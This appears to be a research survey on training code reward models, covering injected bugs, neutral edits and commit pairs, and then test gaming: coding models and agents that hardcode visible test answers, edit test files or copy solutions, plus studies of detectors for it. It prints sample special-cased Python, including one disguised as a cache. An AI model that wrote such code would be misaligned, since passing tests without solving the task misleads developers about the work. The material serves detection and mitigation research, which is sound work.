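| Defect | Neutral edit with a similar appearance |
|---|---|
| `+ 1` becomes `+ 0` | `+ 1` becomes `+ 1 + 0` |
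| `k < 1` becomes `k <= 1` | `k < 1` becomes `k <= 0` |
| delete `k < 1 or` | delete `or k > len(xs)` |

The neutral edit in the last row is mutant C. A reward model that penalises any half-finished guard would lower its score for both edits in that row, so the developer would see that the model was using a shortcut.

### Neutral edits as training pairs

Amin and colleagues used neutral edits only for testing, but a developer can also train on them. Equivalent mutants such as C can be used the same way, but somebody has to prove each one equivalent. Neutral operators produce equivalent programs on demand.

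In the formula Δ = a·K + b·M, M no longer equals K in every pair. The next table gives the loss on four kinds of pair for a model that relies only on correctness (a = 3, b = 0) and one that relies only on marks of editing (a = 0, b = 3).

| Pair | Gap | Loss, correctness only | Loss, marks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chosen over a defect | a + b | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| Neutral edit chosen over a defect | a | 0.049 | 0.693 |
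| Repaired program chosen over the failure it came from | a − b | 0.049 | 3.049 |
| Original and neutral edit, once in each order | b or −b | 0.693 | 1.549 |

These two models have the same loss on ordinary injection pairs, but the marks-only model has a higher loss on the other three kinds of pair, and its loss is highest on repairs. In a repair pair, the policy writes the wrong program and the developer fixes it with the smallest edit possible, so the edited program is better. If a dataset has equal numbers of injections and repairs, and both kinds of edit leave similar marks, the model can't lower its loss by using the marks.

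Neither program is better in the last row's pairs, so the developer includes each pair twice, with the labels swapped the second time. The loss on these pairs is lowest, at 0.693, when the gap is zero, so training on them pushes b towards zero.

Neutral edits are easy to make, since the developer only has to rerun the tests to catch a faulty operator. They only keep the model from relying on the marks they imitate. Inserting comments at random teaches a model to ignore comments, but it will still give programs containing `+ 0` lower scores if `+ 0` appears only in rejected programs.

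### Pairs from commits and weaker models

Developers can also get a worse program without adding bugs to a good one. When a programmer fixes a bug, the commit contains both versions, and the earlier one can serve as the rejected program. Developers can also have a weak model write a program and a stronger model improve it.

*Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used both commits and programs written by a weaker model to train CodeFavor, which reads two programs together and picks the better one. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model filtered out unclear changes from 22,469 Python commits, wrote a task for each remaining one, and rephrased the code before and after the change to make the difference clearer. This produced 20,641 pairs. For the second source, the 8-billion-parameter version attempted 50,661 tasks, and the larger model reviewed the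 results and revised 82.1% of them, which produced 41,595 pairs.

The labels in these pairs are based on whether the code came before or after a commit, or on the larger model's opinion, rather than on tests. In the revised pairs, the chosen program always comes from the larger model, so its source also distinguishes it from the rejected program. Liu and colleagues deleted the comments from these pairs to remove one source of bias, because a model's comments can make faulty code "sound right".

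CodePMP, another method from 2024, skips the review and labels the stronger model's program as better than the weaker model's. This takes even less work, but the label depends only on which model wrote each program. If both programs work, or only the weaker model's does, the reward model learns a wrong preference.

In these sources, M is −1 instead of 1, because a commit or a revision usually makes a program better, while an injected edit makes it worse. Mixing them with injected bugs could therefore weaken the shortcut. This would work best if both kinds of edit were made to the same kind of code. If the commits come from large projects and the mutants from short exercises, a model can recognise the source and use a separate shortcut for each.

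*Themis* is the largest public example of such a mixture, with more than 350,000 pairs. Paul and colleagues combined injected bugs with commits, competition programs and model-written answers. Injected bugs account for less than 16% of the pairs. Each commit changes one file for one purpose. The pairs cover correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security.

The team also built a benchmark of about 8,900 pairs and tested dozens of existing reward models on it. On HumanEvalPack, where people had inserted bugs into short programs by hand, scores were too high to separate good reward models from weak ones. Most models did substantially worse on bug fixes from commits, so a high score on inserted bugs again did not predict a high score on real ones.

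The bugs may not account for all of that gap. Programs in commits are often longer and may depend on files that the reward model can't see, and a language model wrote their task descriptions afterwards. Some commit pairs could be hard for those reasons even if the bug is ordinary.

The 8-billion-parameter *Themis* model ranked 91.75% of the correctness pairs correctly, compared with 87.42% for CodeScaler's model of the same size, which was trained on sampled failures. But *Themis* had an advantage, because its training data included commits collected in much the same way as those in the benchmark, though from different projects. The main ablations vary the quality criterion, the programming language and the training losses. None removes the injected bugs or any other single data source, so the result doesn't show how much each source contributed.

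The 8-billion-parameter *Themis* model and CodeScaler each ranked 72% to 75% of pairs correctly, depending on the programming language, on a separate set altered with tricks known to mislead automatic judges. The 32-billion-parameter *Themis* model reached 81% to 83%. At 8 billion parameters, the broader mixture gave no clear protection against misleading surface features, and a larger model helped more.

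## Rejected programs that pass the tests by special-casing them

Most of the bugs described so far are slips in code that otherwise does its job. A special-cased program skips the job and returns stored answers to the tests. With only the original visible test to pass, the special-cased `moving_average` from earlier becomes shorter:

```python
def moving_average(xs, k):
    if xs == [1, 2, 3, 4] and k == 2:
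        return [1.5, 2.5, 3.5]
    return []
```

A program can pass its tests by special-casing them. A developer who wants a reward model to score such a program below a correct one needs examples of special-casing, and has to distinguish them from ordinary bugs and from correct programs that store answers for good reasons.

### How special-casing differs from an ordinary bug

Mutant B, the version without the check for k below 1, also passes the visible test and fails a hidden one. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, warn that this pattern is not by itself evidence of gaming, because ordinary mistakes produce it too. But the two programs fail on different inputs:

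| Input | Correct answer | Mutant B | Special-cased program |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, k = 2 (visible test) | `[1.5, 2.5, 3.5]` | right | right |
| `[1, 2, 3, 5]`, k = 2 | `[1.5, 2.5, 4.0]` | right | wrong |
| `[5, 7]`, k = 2 | `[6.0]` | right | wrong |
| `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, k = 0 | `[]` | wrong | right |

Mutant B fails only when k is below 1. The special-cased program fails on every input that has a window to average, except the one in the test. It gets k = 0 right only because it returns an empty list by default. If the only hidden test used k = 0, it would reject Mutant B, which is nearly correct, and pass the special-cased program, which computes no averages.

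The special-cased program also depends on the visible test. If that test had used `[2, 4, 6, 8]`, the program would contain different constants, while mutant B would have the same bug. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, looks for chains of `if` statements that check for the exact inputs in the tests. It checks a suspicious branch by changing the input slightly, as in the second row of the table.

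As a working definition, a program special-cases a test if it checks for that test's input and returns a hard-coded answer instead of computing it, even though the task gives no reason to treat that input separately.

### Correct programs that store answers

Many good programs meet the first two conditions. Two checks help separate them from programs that special-case the tests. One runs the program on inputs close to the test's, and the other deletes the stored answer and runs everything again.

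| Program | Inputs close to the test's | After deleting the stored answer | Special-casing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special-cased `moving_average` | wrong | only the visible test changes | yes |
| Table of the days in each month | right | that month fails | no |
| `factorial` with a base case for 0 | right | every input fails | no |
| Cache that the program fills itself | right | same answers, but slower | no |
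| Correct but slow program | right, if given enough time | nothing to delete | no |
| Full `moving_average` plus a stored answer | right | same answers | yes |

The table of months is not special-casing, even though it stores the tested answers, because it covers all twelve months that the task allows and the programmer would have written the same table for any test. A table containing only the tested months would be special-casing.

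A legitimate base case is harder for a simple rule to distinguish from special-casing. Suppose a visible test checks that `factorial(0)` is 1, and the program begins with `if n == 0: return 1`. The code checks for the test's input and returns the expected answer, as a special-cased program would. But the definition of a factorial treats 0 separately, and the calculation for every larger number ends at that line. Khalifa and colleagues had a language model flag any solution that copies specific values from the visible tests, or that returns fixed values meant to pass them without working more generally. Read literally, the first criterion would flag the base case. The model's labels had moderate to substantial agreement with human ones, with Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) between 0.60 and 0.81.

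A cache stores answers that the program computed earlier, so it is empty when the program starts. Filling it beforehand with the tests' expected answers is special-casing, even though the code that reads the cache looks the same. The developer therefore has to check where the entries came from.

A slow program can pass the visible tests but time out on larger hidden ones. Its code doesn't refer to the tests, so it belongs with ordinary bugs.

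The last program in the table is the hardest to classify because it contains the special-cased `if` statement followed by the complete, correct function. It gives the same result as the original on every possible test, so it solves the task equally well. But the only purpose of the added branch is to recognise a test, and a policy that adds such branches when it can solve the task may rely on them when it can't.

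In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) give each program two labels. One records whether the final code contains a shortcut, and the other records whether it also passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. Their data comes from an 8-billion-parameter model solving competition problems. In the part where the model could not edit the tests, 20,792 programs contained a shortcut. Of these, 16,340 passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones, 150 passed the hidden tests, and the remaining 4,300 or so failed a visible test. The prompts were designed to elicit shortcuts, so these numbers don't show how often a model takes them unprompted. They do suggest that working programs with a redundant shortcut are rare, since they made up under 1% of the programs with shortcuts.

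Two labels also make sense for preference data. A developer who wants scores to reflect only correctness can leave out the 150 programs, since pairing them with clean programs would resemble training on equivalent mutants. A developer who wants to discourage special-casing can mark them as rejected, but that label reflects a decision about policy behaviour rather than a fact about the output.

Some programs fall between a bug and special-casing. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, a benchmark of test gaming, describe a program that tries every possibility for small inputs and returns 0 for large ones, because 0 is usually right. It relies on a guess about the tests in general but doesn't recognise any specific test. They call such programs heuristic solutions and count them separately from hardcoded answers. In another case, the checker required a different number of decimal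 places for each answer. The program calculated the answer correctly, then compared it with known values to choose how many digits to print. The team judged this legitimate because only the format was stored. That seems fair, but the program would be a poor preferred example in a preference pair, because it would teach the reward model to accept code that recognises test cases.

### Making special-cased programs

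The easiest method is to use a rule: a script turns the inputs and expected outputs of the visible tests into `if` statements, followed by a default answer. Every such program passes the visible tests by construction, and the hidden tests confirm that it fails on other inputs. As with other rules, the programs all look alike, so a reward model can learn to give low scores to any function that opens with a comparison and a fixed return value. Correct programs with base cases or lookup tables can look the same, so they are good chosen programs to include alongside the rejected ones.

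A language model produces more varied programs. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) used one to generate many plausible but wrong fixes for a study of bug-reproduction tests, which are written from a bug report to show that the bug exists. Researchers usually accept such a test if it fails on the buggy code and passes on the developers' fix. The study checked whether accepted tests also reject wrong fixes.

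GPT-5-mini wrote 280 rejected programs for each task, 56 with each of five operators. The operator closest to special-casing adds a guard for the test's input. In the paper's example, the code returns a precomputed output for that input and otherwise calls the same buggy function as before. Three other operators hide the symptom that the test checks for, apply only part of the developers' fix, or replace the fix's main expression with a similar one. The fifth gives the model no particular guidance.

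The results combine all 280 patches across operators, so they don't show how many of the 56 guards passed. For the median test, 20.2% of the patches, or about 57, passed the generated test but failed the developers' own. This share was below 5% for 315 of the 1,104 accepted tests and at least 50% for 260.

These shares depend heavily on how the patches were made. GPT-5-mini wrote them with access to the developers' fix and both tests. In the printed prompt, the goal is a patch that passes one test and fails the other, but in the main text it is a patch that passes both and leaves the bug in place. Either way, the rates are for deliberate attempts to get past a test, which would be harder for a policy without access to the fix or the hidden tests.

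For preference data, the useful patches are the ones that pass the generated test and fail the developers'. The existing buggy program serves as a control, since it differs from the patched version only in lacking the guard. Neither version fixes the bug, so a reward model that scores the guarded one higher has learned to reward special-casing, even if it ranks the real fix above both.

Developers can also collect special-cased programs from models that were trying to earn a reward. These programs are more realistic but can be scarce. Gabor and colleagues gave 154 hard competition problems to three coding agents from 2025, which could read and edit the test files. On the 145 problems with sound tests, the agents hardcoded answers in 4 of 435 attempts. On the other nine, where the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the task, they hardcoded answers in 9 of 27 attempts. The higher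 rate makes sense because some of those tests were almost impossible to pass otherwise. A dataset built from problems with faulty tests would contain more special-casing, but much of it would be a response to bad tests rather than hard tasks.

Models that have already learned to game tests also produce such programs. Khalifa and colleagues trained models on an arithmetic game in which a program could pass by changing the checker or the problem, then gave them ordinary HumanEval tasks with up to three visible tests. After this training, the judge flagged 41% of one 7-billion-parameter coding model's passing solutions as gaming, up from 4%. These solutions mostly hardcoded the visible tests, although the game had taught the model a different trick.

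### Datasets of test gaming

School of Reward Hacks, a 2025 dataset by Taylor and colleagues, collects examples of gaming in short tasks. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) describe the coding examples as single exchanges, with hardcoded test answers among them. Khalifa and colleagues note that most of the dataset's demonstrations are deliberately selected examples of gaming. Taylor and colleagues built it to train models to imitate these examples and see whether they then misbehaved on unrelated tasks, which they did, according to the paper's title. In a preference dataset, the same examples would go on the rejected side. Mistakenly training a model to imitate them could lead it to game tests. In *Countdown-Code*, about 1.2% of the 15,599 model-written solutions that passed the tests had gamed them.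 After fine-tuning on that set, several models that had not gamed the tests before learned to do so during reinforcement learning.

Deshpande and colleagues built TRACE to measure how well language models detect gaming. It has 517 conversations between a user and a coding agent, averaging about 26 messages each, and 249 of them contain no gaming. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the conversations from a list of 54 kinds of gaming. Three software engineers checked whether each conversation was realistic and whether it contained gaming, and they accepted about 81%. Their agreement on whether a conversation contained gaming had a kappa of 0.78.

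The list includes special-casing, such as hardcoded outputs and code that recognises test inputs. It also includes changing or deleting the tests, finding the answers in outside sources, and interfering with the environment that runs the code. These act on something other than the solution, so a reward model that reads only the submitted program may have no evidence of them. *HACKTRACE* shows that the kind of shortcut depends heavily on the setting. When the model could edit the tests, 98.2% of the shortcuts in the test set involved editing them.

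TRACE also counts inefficient algorithms, deliberately omitted edge cases and padded comments as gaming. By that standard, the slow program would be gaming, and so would mutant B if its author left out the check on purpose, which a reader can't tell from the code alone. A developer who uses TRACE's labels to identify special-casing should therefore keep only the categories that concern test inputs.

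The best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged one conversation at a time and 63% when it compared several. Both figures are averages of two F1 scores, one for each class, which combine precision and recall, although Deshpande and colleagues describe the second figure as the share of gaming that the model detected. On the benchmark's mix of conversations, a detector that called every one harmless would score about 33%, so 45% is a weak result. Claude Opus 4.5 never raised a false alarm when judging single conversations, but it missed most of the gaming.

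Most reward models learn from pairs but score each program alone, so the gain from comparison matters for them. Scoring programs alone may put them in the harder of the two settings, though the detectors in TRACE were not trained for the task.

Detectors also did much better on some kinds of gaming than on others. Deshpande and colleagues call gaming syntactic if it leaves a mechanical trace in the code, as special-casing and altered tests do. They call it semantic if recognising it requires understanding what the user wanted, as with leaked information or misused tools. Scores ranged from 0.6 to 0.95 on the syntactic kinds and from 0 to 0.4 on the semantic ones. However, these scores measure whether a detector named the right kind of gaming after it had correctly flagged a problem. They show that semantic gaming is harder to identify, but are only indirect evidence that it is harder to detect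 in the first place. The result is encouraging for special-casing, since the stored answers are in the code.

Detectors tended not to flag gaming if the user in the conversation had accepted the result or the agent had been open about it. A judge given only the task and the program avoids this problem.

### Hidden tests and model judges as labellers

Developers can use either hidden tests or a language model to identify special-cased programs. *EvilGenie* compares the two methods. It held out 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and had several language models judge each program from the problem statement and the code. People then reviewed the cases that any method had flagged.

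Fourteen programs passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one:

| What the program did | Number |
|---|---|
| Gamed the tests | 7 |
| Used a heuristic | 3 |
| Used a correct but slow algorithm | 3 |
| Missed an edge case | 1 |

So half of the programs that this rule selects had not gamed the tests in the strict sense. The rule also misses many that had. The benchmark's tables together show another four programs that gamed the tests and passed everything, mostly on the problems with faulty tests. Three more failed even the visible tests, which can happen when an agent hardcodes only some of the answers.

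The model judges did better. On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one program and missed none. Over all problems, its false-positive rate was 1% and its false-negative rate was 16.7%, but it missed two of only 12 cases, so the true false-negative rate could be very different. People also didn't review every program that all the methods had passed, so some gaming could have gone unnoticed.

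Both misses came from one problem with an incorrect test. The task asked for positive integers, but the test required an answer containing 0, and the agent had added special logic to produce it. The judge didn't see the tests, so the extra logic may have looked like an honest mistake. Jiang and colleagues gave their judge, GPT-5.4, the tests and the results of running the code along with the code itself. A second model agreed with GPT-5.4 on whether a shortcut was present for 95.9% of 107,035 programs, and a human check agreed for 97.0% of 305. One person did that check with help from a language model, so it is a fairly weak test of the labels.

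Competition problems are probably an easy case for judges. Gabor and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which GPT-5 had the same false-negative rate on more complex tasks but a false-positive rate of 4.6%.

Even a 1% false-positive rate is a problem when special-casing is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 programs are special-cased. At *EvilGenie*'s overall error rates, the judge would find about 83 of them and wrongly flag 99 others, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. It helps to run the hidden tests first and judge only the programs that fail them. If half of those programs are special-cased, as in *EvilGenie*, the judge would be right about nearly 99% of the programs it flags, assuming its error rates stay the same on this more difficult selection. The filter would still miss special-cased programs that pass every test.

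To mark a program as rejected against a correct one, the developer needs only the failed hidden test, because a slow program and a special-cased one are both worse than a correct and fast one. The developer needs the judge only to control how much special-casing the training set contains, or to measure whether a reward model penalises special-casing in particular.

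## Whether learning from injected bugs carries over to test gaming

A script can produce ordinary bugs by the thousand, but special-cased programs are hard to collect and need extra checks to label. A reward model trained on ordinary bugs would save developers a lot of work if it also gave low scores to special-casing. No published study appears to have trained a reward model on ordinary injected bugs and then used it to score exploits, meaning programs that pass their tests by gaming them.

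The argument that learning from injected bugs carries over to test gaming has three premises. The first is that bugs and exploits both give wrong answers on inputs that the visible tests miss. The second is that pairs of programs that differ only in a defect teach a model to look for such wrong answers. The third is that the model can then recognise them in code that a policy wrote, even if that code looks nothing like a mutant.

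### Wrong answers that the visible tests miss

Let f be the function that the task asks for, V the set of inputs in the visible tests, and X the set of all inputs that the task allows. A wrong program c gets past the visible tests if

c(x) = f(x) for every x in V, but c(x) ≠ f(x) for some x in X

Mutant B of `moving_average`, which lacks the check for k below 1, and the special-cased version both meet this condition. *The Verification Horizon* likewise classes reward hacking as a special case of false positives, in which an agent passes the tests without solving the task. A reward model that could estimate whether a program is right on all of X would score both programs below a correct one, even without any notion of gaming.

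Special-cased programs tend to be very wrong. *X-Coder* (2026), a study of training on synthetic competition problems, examined 700 programs from a model trained with reinforcement learning. Of these, 56 hardcoded sample inputs and outputs, and another four returned a constant or a similarly trivial guess. Fifty-nine of those 60 programs failed every hidden test. The other also contained a correct general algorithm, so its stored answers had no effect.

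Some test gaming produces correct code. When the Qwen Team reviewed one of its models on repair tasks, it found that the model had retrieved an existing solution in 4.3% of attempts. Those attempts passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts. A correct copied fix gives no wrong answers, so a reward model that reads only the final code has no basis for marking it down. Such cases limit the premise, but it still holds for special-casing that replaces the algorithm. Developers can deal with copied solutions by restricting the agent's access or monitoring its actions.

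A harder objection, which also limits the coupling effect, is that a reward model only reads the code, where a missing check looks nothing like test gaming. A model could become very good at spotting missing checks without learning to notice that a program meant to compute an average never does so.

### What a small edit teaches

The next premise, that training on closely matched pairs prevents this narrow kind of learning, is only partly true. Such pairs rule out length, style and algorithm as shortcuts, but the model can still learn to detect marks of editing, such as `+ 0`, instead of learning the general lesson, which is to detect programs that return wrong answers.

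Researchers have tried the same idea on ordinary language. They make the smallest change that reverses a sentence's label, such as turning "a gripping film" into "a dull film" in a review, and train a model on both versions. They hope the model learns what determines the label and ignores everything else.

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested this on natural language inference, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Models trained with the edited pairs generalised no better than models trained on a similar amount of ordinary data, and were sometimes less robust on difficult examples.

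*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) suggests this may happen because models learn only the features that somebody edited. If every edit inserts or removes a negation, the model learns about negation and may miss other words that change the meaning. Similarly, a model trained on mutants could easily learn to recognize shifted bounds, missing checks and swapped operators without working out what a program returns.

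More varied edits might help. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), models that classify text as positive or negative did better on unfamiliar data when trained on freer rewrites of sentences than when trained on minimal edits. The equivalent for code is to pair larger model-written bugs with their repaired versions. In one encouraging example from code, the reward model that Zhou and colleagues trained partly on mutants responded to a change in the task description alone, though it may have had that ability before training.

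The language studies used older models and short texts, so they are weak evidence about current reward models. But they do show that a model trained on closely matched pairs may still not learn the general lesson.

### Recognising a defect in a policy's code

Suppose the reward model does learn something general from mutants. It still has to apply that to code like this, which passes the visible test on `[1, 2, 3, 4]` with k = 2:

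```python
def moving_average(xs, k):
    """Return the mean of each window of k consecutive numbers."""
    cache = {((1, 2, 3, 4), 2): [1.5, 2.5, 3.5]}
    return cache.get((tuple(xs), k), [])
```

The description at the top matches the task, the name `cache` suggests an ordinary way to save time, and nothing looks half-deleted. This code has no loop, whereas single-edit mutants of `moving_average` nearly always keep the loop and have one fault in or around it.

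Even for ordinary bugs, what a detector learns from injected examples doesn't always carry over to real ones. He and colleagues found that their detector lost 56% of its recall on real bugs. McAleese and colleagues note that the bugs their contractors inserted were more severe on average than those people had noticed in ChatGPT's code, and did not follow the natural distribution of model errors.

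The best argument that learning from injected bugs carries over to test gaming is that language models can already recognise special-casing. Jiang and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter model that hadn't been trained for the task the problem, the visible tests and the finished program, and asked whether the program took a shortcut. When the coding model couldn't edit the tests, the 8-billion-parameter model separated shortcuts from honest attempts at the same problem with an AUC of 0.995. Even a simple classifier based on seven features of the text, such as the share of expected outputs that appear in the code, reached 0.978. A reward model usually starts from a general language model, so training may only need to connect this ability to the reward model's score.

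That setting made the judge's task easier, though. The prompt defined printing the expected outputs as success, so the coding model gained nothing by disguising them. The judge also saw the visible tests and a question that named the shortcut. Training on mutants provides no such tests or question, and it doesn't reward a model for noticing stored answers.

A model trained to find failing inputs might detect test gaming better than one that outputs only a score. The score-only model never has to name a failing input, so it may not learn to look for one. The program above would fail on almost any new list, however natural its code looks. Bottman and Oblomkov reward their model for giving an input on which a buggy program fails, but their held-out test contains only 337 mutants and matching correct programs, with no exploits.

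### Three kinds of transfer

"Transfer to test gaming" can mean three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

| Trained on | Tested on | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bugs | Special-casing | The kind of defect |
| Special-casing made on request | Special-casing that a policy produced by itself | How the program came about |
| Special-casing | Other gaming, such as edited tests | Where the evidence is |

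The argument that learning from bugs carries over to exploits concerns the top row, for which there is no direct evidence. The other two rows matter to a developer who trains on special-cased programs instead of ordinary bugs.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether detectors trained on requested special-casing also catch spontaneous special-casing. They trained the detectors on programs from prompts that invited shortcuts, then removed the invitation and collected 4,000 new attempts at 125 held-out problems. The share of attempts that used shortcuts fell from 22% to 0.9% (37 programs). At a threshold that gave a 1% false-alarm rate on the original test set, the detectors caught between 70% and 87% of these 37 programs and flagged at most 0.4% of the attempts without shortcuts.

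This is a good result for detectors that nobody had adjusted to the new prompt. However, the same model wrote the code in both cases, and the 37 shortcuts came from only ten problems. The detectors also use a language model's internal states. The version closest to a reward model, which processes only the finished files, detected the fewest shortcuts, about 26 of the 37.

Whether a reward model that detects special-casing also detects other gaming depends first on what its input includes. The seven-feature classifier takes only the solution as input, and its AUC fell to 0.614 when the coding model could edit the tests, because most of the evidence was then in the test file. The untrained judge was given that file, but its AUC still fell from 0.995 to 0.672, so its ability to detect hardcoded answers didn't make it good at detecting weakened tests.

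Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, give some reason for optimism. They identified directions in a coding model's internal states associated with gaming, and reduced gaming by shifting the states away from them. Directions taken from coding tasks also reduced gaming in ordinary-language tasks. Different forms of gaming may therefore share something inside the model doing the gaming, but a reward model that reads the finished code has no access to that model's internal states.

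### Evidence from RH-Detect

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) offers the broadest comparison of how well detectors work on different kinds of gaming. It combines parts of eleven public datasets into a common format with 92,761 entries. These cover reward hacking in general, including test gaming, padded writing and telling users what they want to hear. The experiments use 5,021 responses from six of the eleven sources. All but one test exclude the multiple-choice questions that make up most of the collection.

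Six language models, with no extra training, read each response and estimated the probability that a user would want it flagged as a reward hack. Accuracy in the table uses a threshold of 50%. The last column compares accuracy on TRACE and METR's MALT, which contain long records of agents using tools, with accuracy on the other four sources.

| Detector | AUC | Accuracy | False alarms | Difference on tool-use sources (points) |
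|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 93.1% | 3.5% | −15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 93.4% | 2.2% | −13.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (not tested on MALT) | 0.960 | 91.7% | 9.4% | not available |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 89.9% | 6.4% | −10.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 86.1% | 6.2% | −12.1 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 75.3% | 35.3% | +9.4 |

The four strongest detectors with results on every source were 10.7 to 15.9 points less accurate on the tool-use records and caught 25 to 28 percentage points less of the gaming there. Quan and colleagues caution that the two groups of sources also differ in length, format, type of gaming and labelling, so the comparison can't show which difference causes the gap.

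To measure transfer, the team fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B as a detector that answers yes or no. For each held-out source, they trained three copies on the remaining sources and tested them only on the held-out one. The table gives the average AUC of the three copies.

| Held-out source | Typical gaming | Did a prompt ask for it? | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown-Code | Removing a check from the test file | No | 0.969 | 0.999 |
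| Jozdien's realistic reward hacks | Hardcoded answers and padded writing | Yes | 0.745 | 0.984 |
| Matonski's prompts | Copying a file of expected answers | Yes | 0.977 | 0.982 |
| MALT | Several kinds, by agents with tools | Sometimes | 0.881 | 0.937 |
| TRACE | 54 kinds, by agents with tools | Yes | 0.716 | 0.742 |
| School of Reward Hacks | Exploiting a scoring rule stated in the task | Yes | 0.869 | 0.729 |
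| Average | | | 0.859 | 0.895 |

The AUC rose on five of the six sources, but Jozdien's dataset accounts for all of the average improvement. The average change over the other five is slightly negative. The gains on Matonski's prompts and TRACE are about the size of the variation between training runs.

On School of Reward Hacks, accuracy fell from 77% to 63%, and the detector became much more confident in its mistakes. Removing this source leaves the smallest training set, with 2,354 examples, but removing Jozdien's dataset leaves only 2,707 and produced the biggest gain, so a lack of data is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Both datasets contain padded writing and gamed coding tasks, so two sources with similar content can still transfer well in only one direction.

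Quan and colleagues then tried reinforcement learning on the same split. The model wrote out its reasoning and a probability p of gaming, and received a reward of 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 for gaming and 0 otherwise. AUC on School of Reward Hacks rose slightly, from 0.862 to 0.879. Reinforcement learning avoided the large drop, but this was a single run and the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

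Countdown-Code is the best evidence here on spontaneous gaming, because none of its prompts asked for gaming, while most of the gaming in the training data came from prompts that did. The detector still ranked the Countdown-Code gaming almost perfectly, but it had done so before training too. All of these exploits remove the same check from the test file, which is probably easy to spot, and none is special-casing.

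Countdown-Code is also the only one of the six sources with examples in the benchmark's "reward tampering" category, so the detector tested on it had never trained on that category. This suggests that detectors can recognise some unfamiliar forms of gaming. But the other sources included examples of edited tests under a different heading, and no detector trained on special-casing alone.

A further test used the multiple-choice questions, which ask about behaviour such as flattery and deception. Training on free-form responses lowered the AUC on multiple-choice questions from 0.587 to 0.445, and training on multiple-choice questions lowered the AUC on free-form responses from 0.783 to 0.492. The format and the behaviour both changed, so either could explain the drops. In both cases, the detector scored above 0.99 on new examples of the kind it had trained on, so those scores would not have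 warned a developer about the drops.

None of the detectors trained on ordinary bugs, so *RH-Detect* leaves open whether a model can learn from those to recognise special-casing.

### Looking for gaming and scoring quality

The untrained detector in *RH-Detect* reached an AUC of 0.962 with a prompt that lists forms of gaming and includes an instruction to look for them. A code reward model gets no such instruction and is trained only to judge which of two programs is better, so the detector's result doesn't show that a reward model would score exploits correctly.

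A test-gaming detector and a quality score should also judge some programs differently. The detector should ignore mutant B if its author forgot the check, but the quality score should still rank mutant B below the original. The detector should flag the full `moving_average` with a redundant stored answer, but a score based only on correctness should not fall. Both should penalize the special-cased program, though for different reasons.

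In Jiang and colleagues' data, predicting whether a program would pass the visible tests did not help find programs that passed by gaming them. The team trained classifiers to make this prediction from a model's internal states. Where the coding model could edit the tests, they compared successful shortcuts with honest passes on the same problem. One classifier gave the shortcut a higher predicted chance of passing in 71% of comparisons, and another did so in 45%. Only 17 problems allowed this comparison, and a reward model trained with hidden tests would have a better target.

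Detectors also usually have more information. In *RH-Detect* they read the whole record, including any tool calls and written reasoning. Removing the reasoning lowered the AUC of Qwen 3.5 Flash only from 0.977 to 0.950 on a subset of 800 responses. The remaining record still showed the agent's actions, which a reward model that reads only the submitted program isn't given.

Developers can use a separate judge to detect test gaming, so that the reward model doesn't have to recognise it by itself. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training system in which a model judge examined each submission that passed the tests, along with the code that checked it. The system gave zero reward to submissions that the judge classed as successful hacks. However, penalising hacks during training also gives the policy an incentive to evade the judge.

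### The missing experiment

A direct test would train four reward models from the same starting model, on the same tasks and with the same number of pairs. For example:

| Training set | Sampled failures | Injected bugs | Special-cased programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled failures alone | 40,000 | 0 | 0 |
| With injected bugs | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| With special-cased programs | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
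| With both | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The training sets have to be the same size because extra data alone could improve a reward model. Huang and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for edited sentences. The set with both injected bugs and special-cased programs has only half as many special-cased programs as the set with no injected bugs, so a fifth run with 30,000 sampled failures and 10,000 special-cased programs would help show what the bugs add.

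The sampled failures first need to be checked for special-casing. If they come from a policy in training, some may already special-case the tests, and the supposed baseline would then include direct training on gaming. The chosen programs need the same check, using hidden tests.

The main test would use exploits written for tasks outside the training sets by a separate policy that learned to game tests during reinforcement learning. In *X-Coder*, 8% of programs had hardcoded samples. At that rate, collecting 500 such programs would take about 6,250 attempts. The researchers should keep only programs that pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones, then confirm that these programs contain special-casing.

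They should also run the code instead of relying on a model's judgment of it. Rajan had a language model predict whether new tests would block known exploits. Of the 61 "yes" predictions that could be checked by running the code, 30 were wrong.

Each reward model would then score every exploit against a correct program for the same task. Let A be the share of these comparisons that the correct program wins. The benefit of injected bugs, as a fraction of the benefit of training on special-casing directly, is

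T = (A_bugs − A_sampled) / (A_special − A_sampled)

If A were 0.70 with sampled failures alone, 0.75 with injected bugs and 0.90 with special-cased programs, T would be 0.25, meaning that injected bugs gave a quarter of the benefit of training directly on special-cased programs. T would mean very little if that direct training barely improved A.

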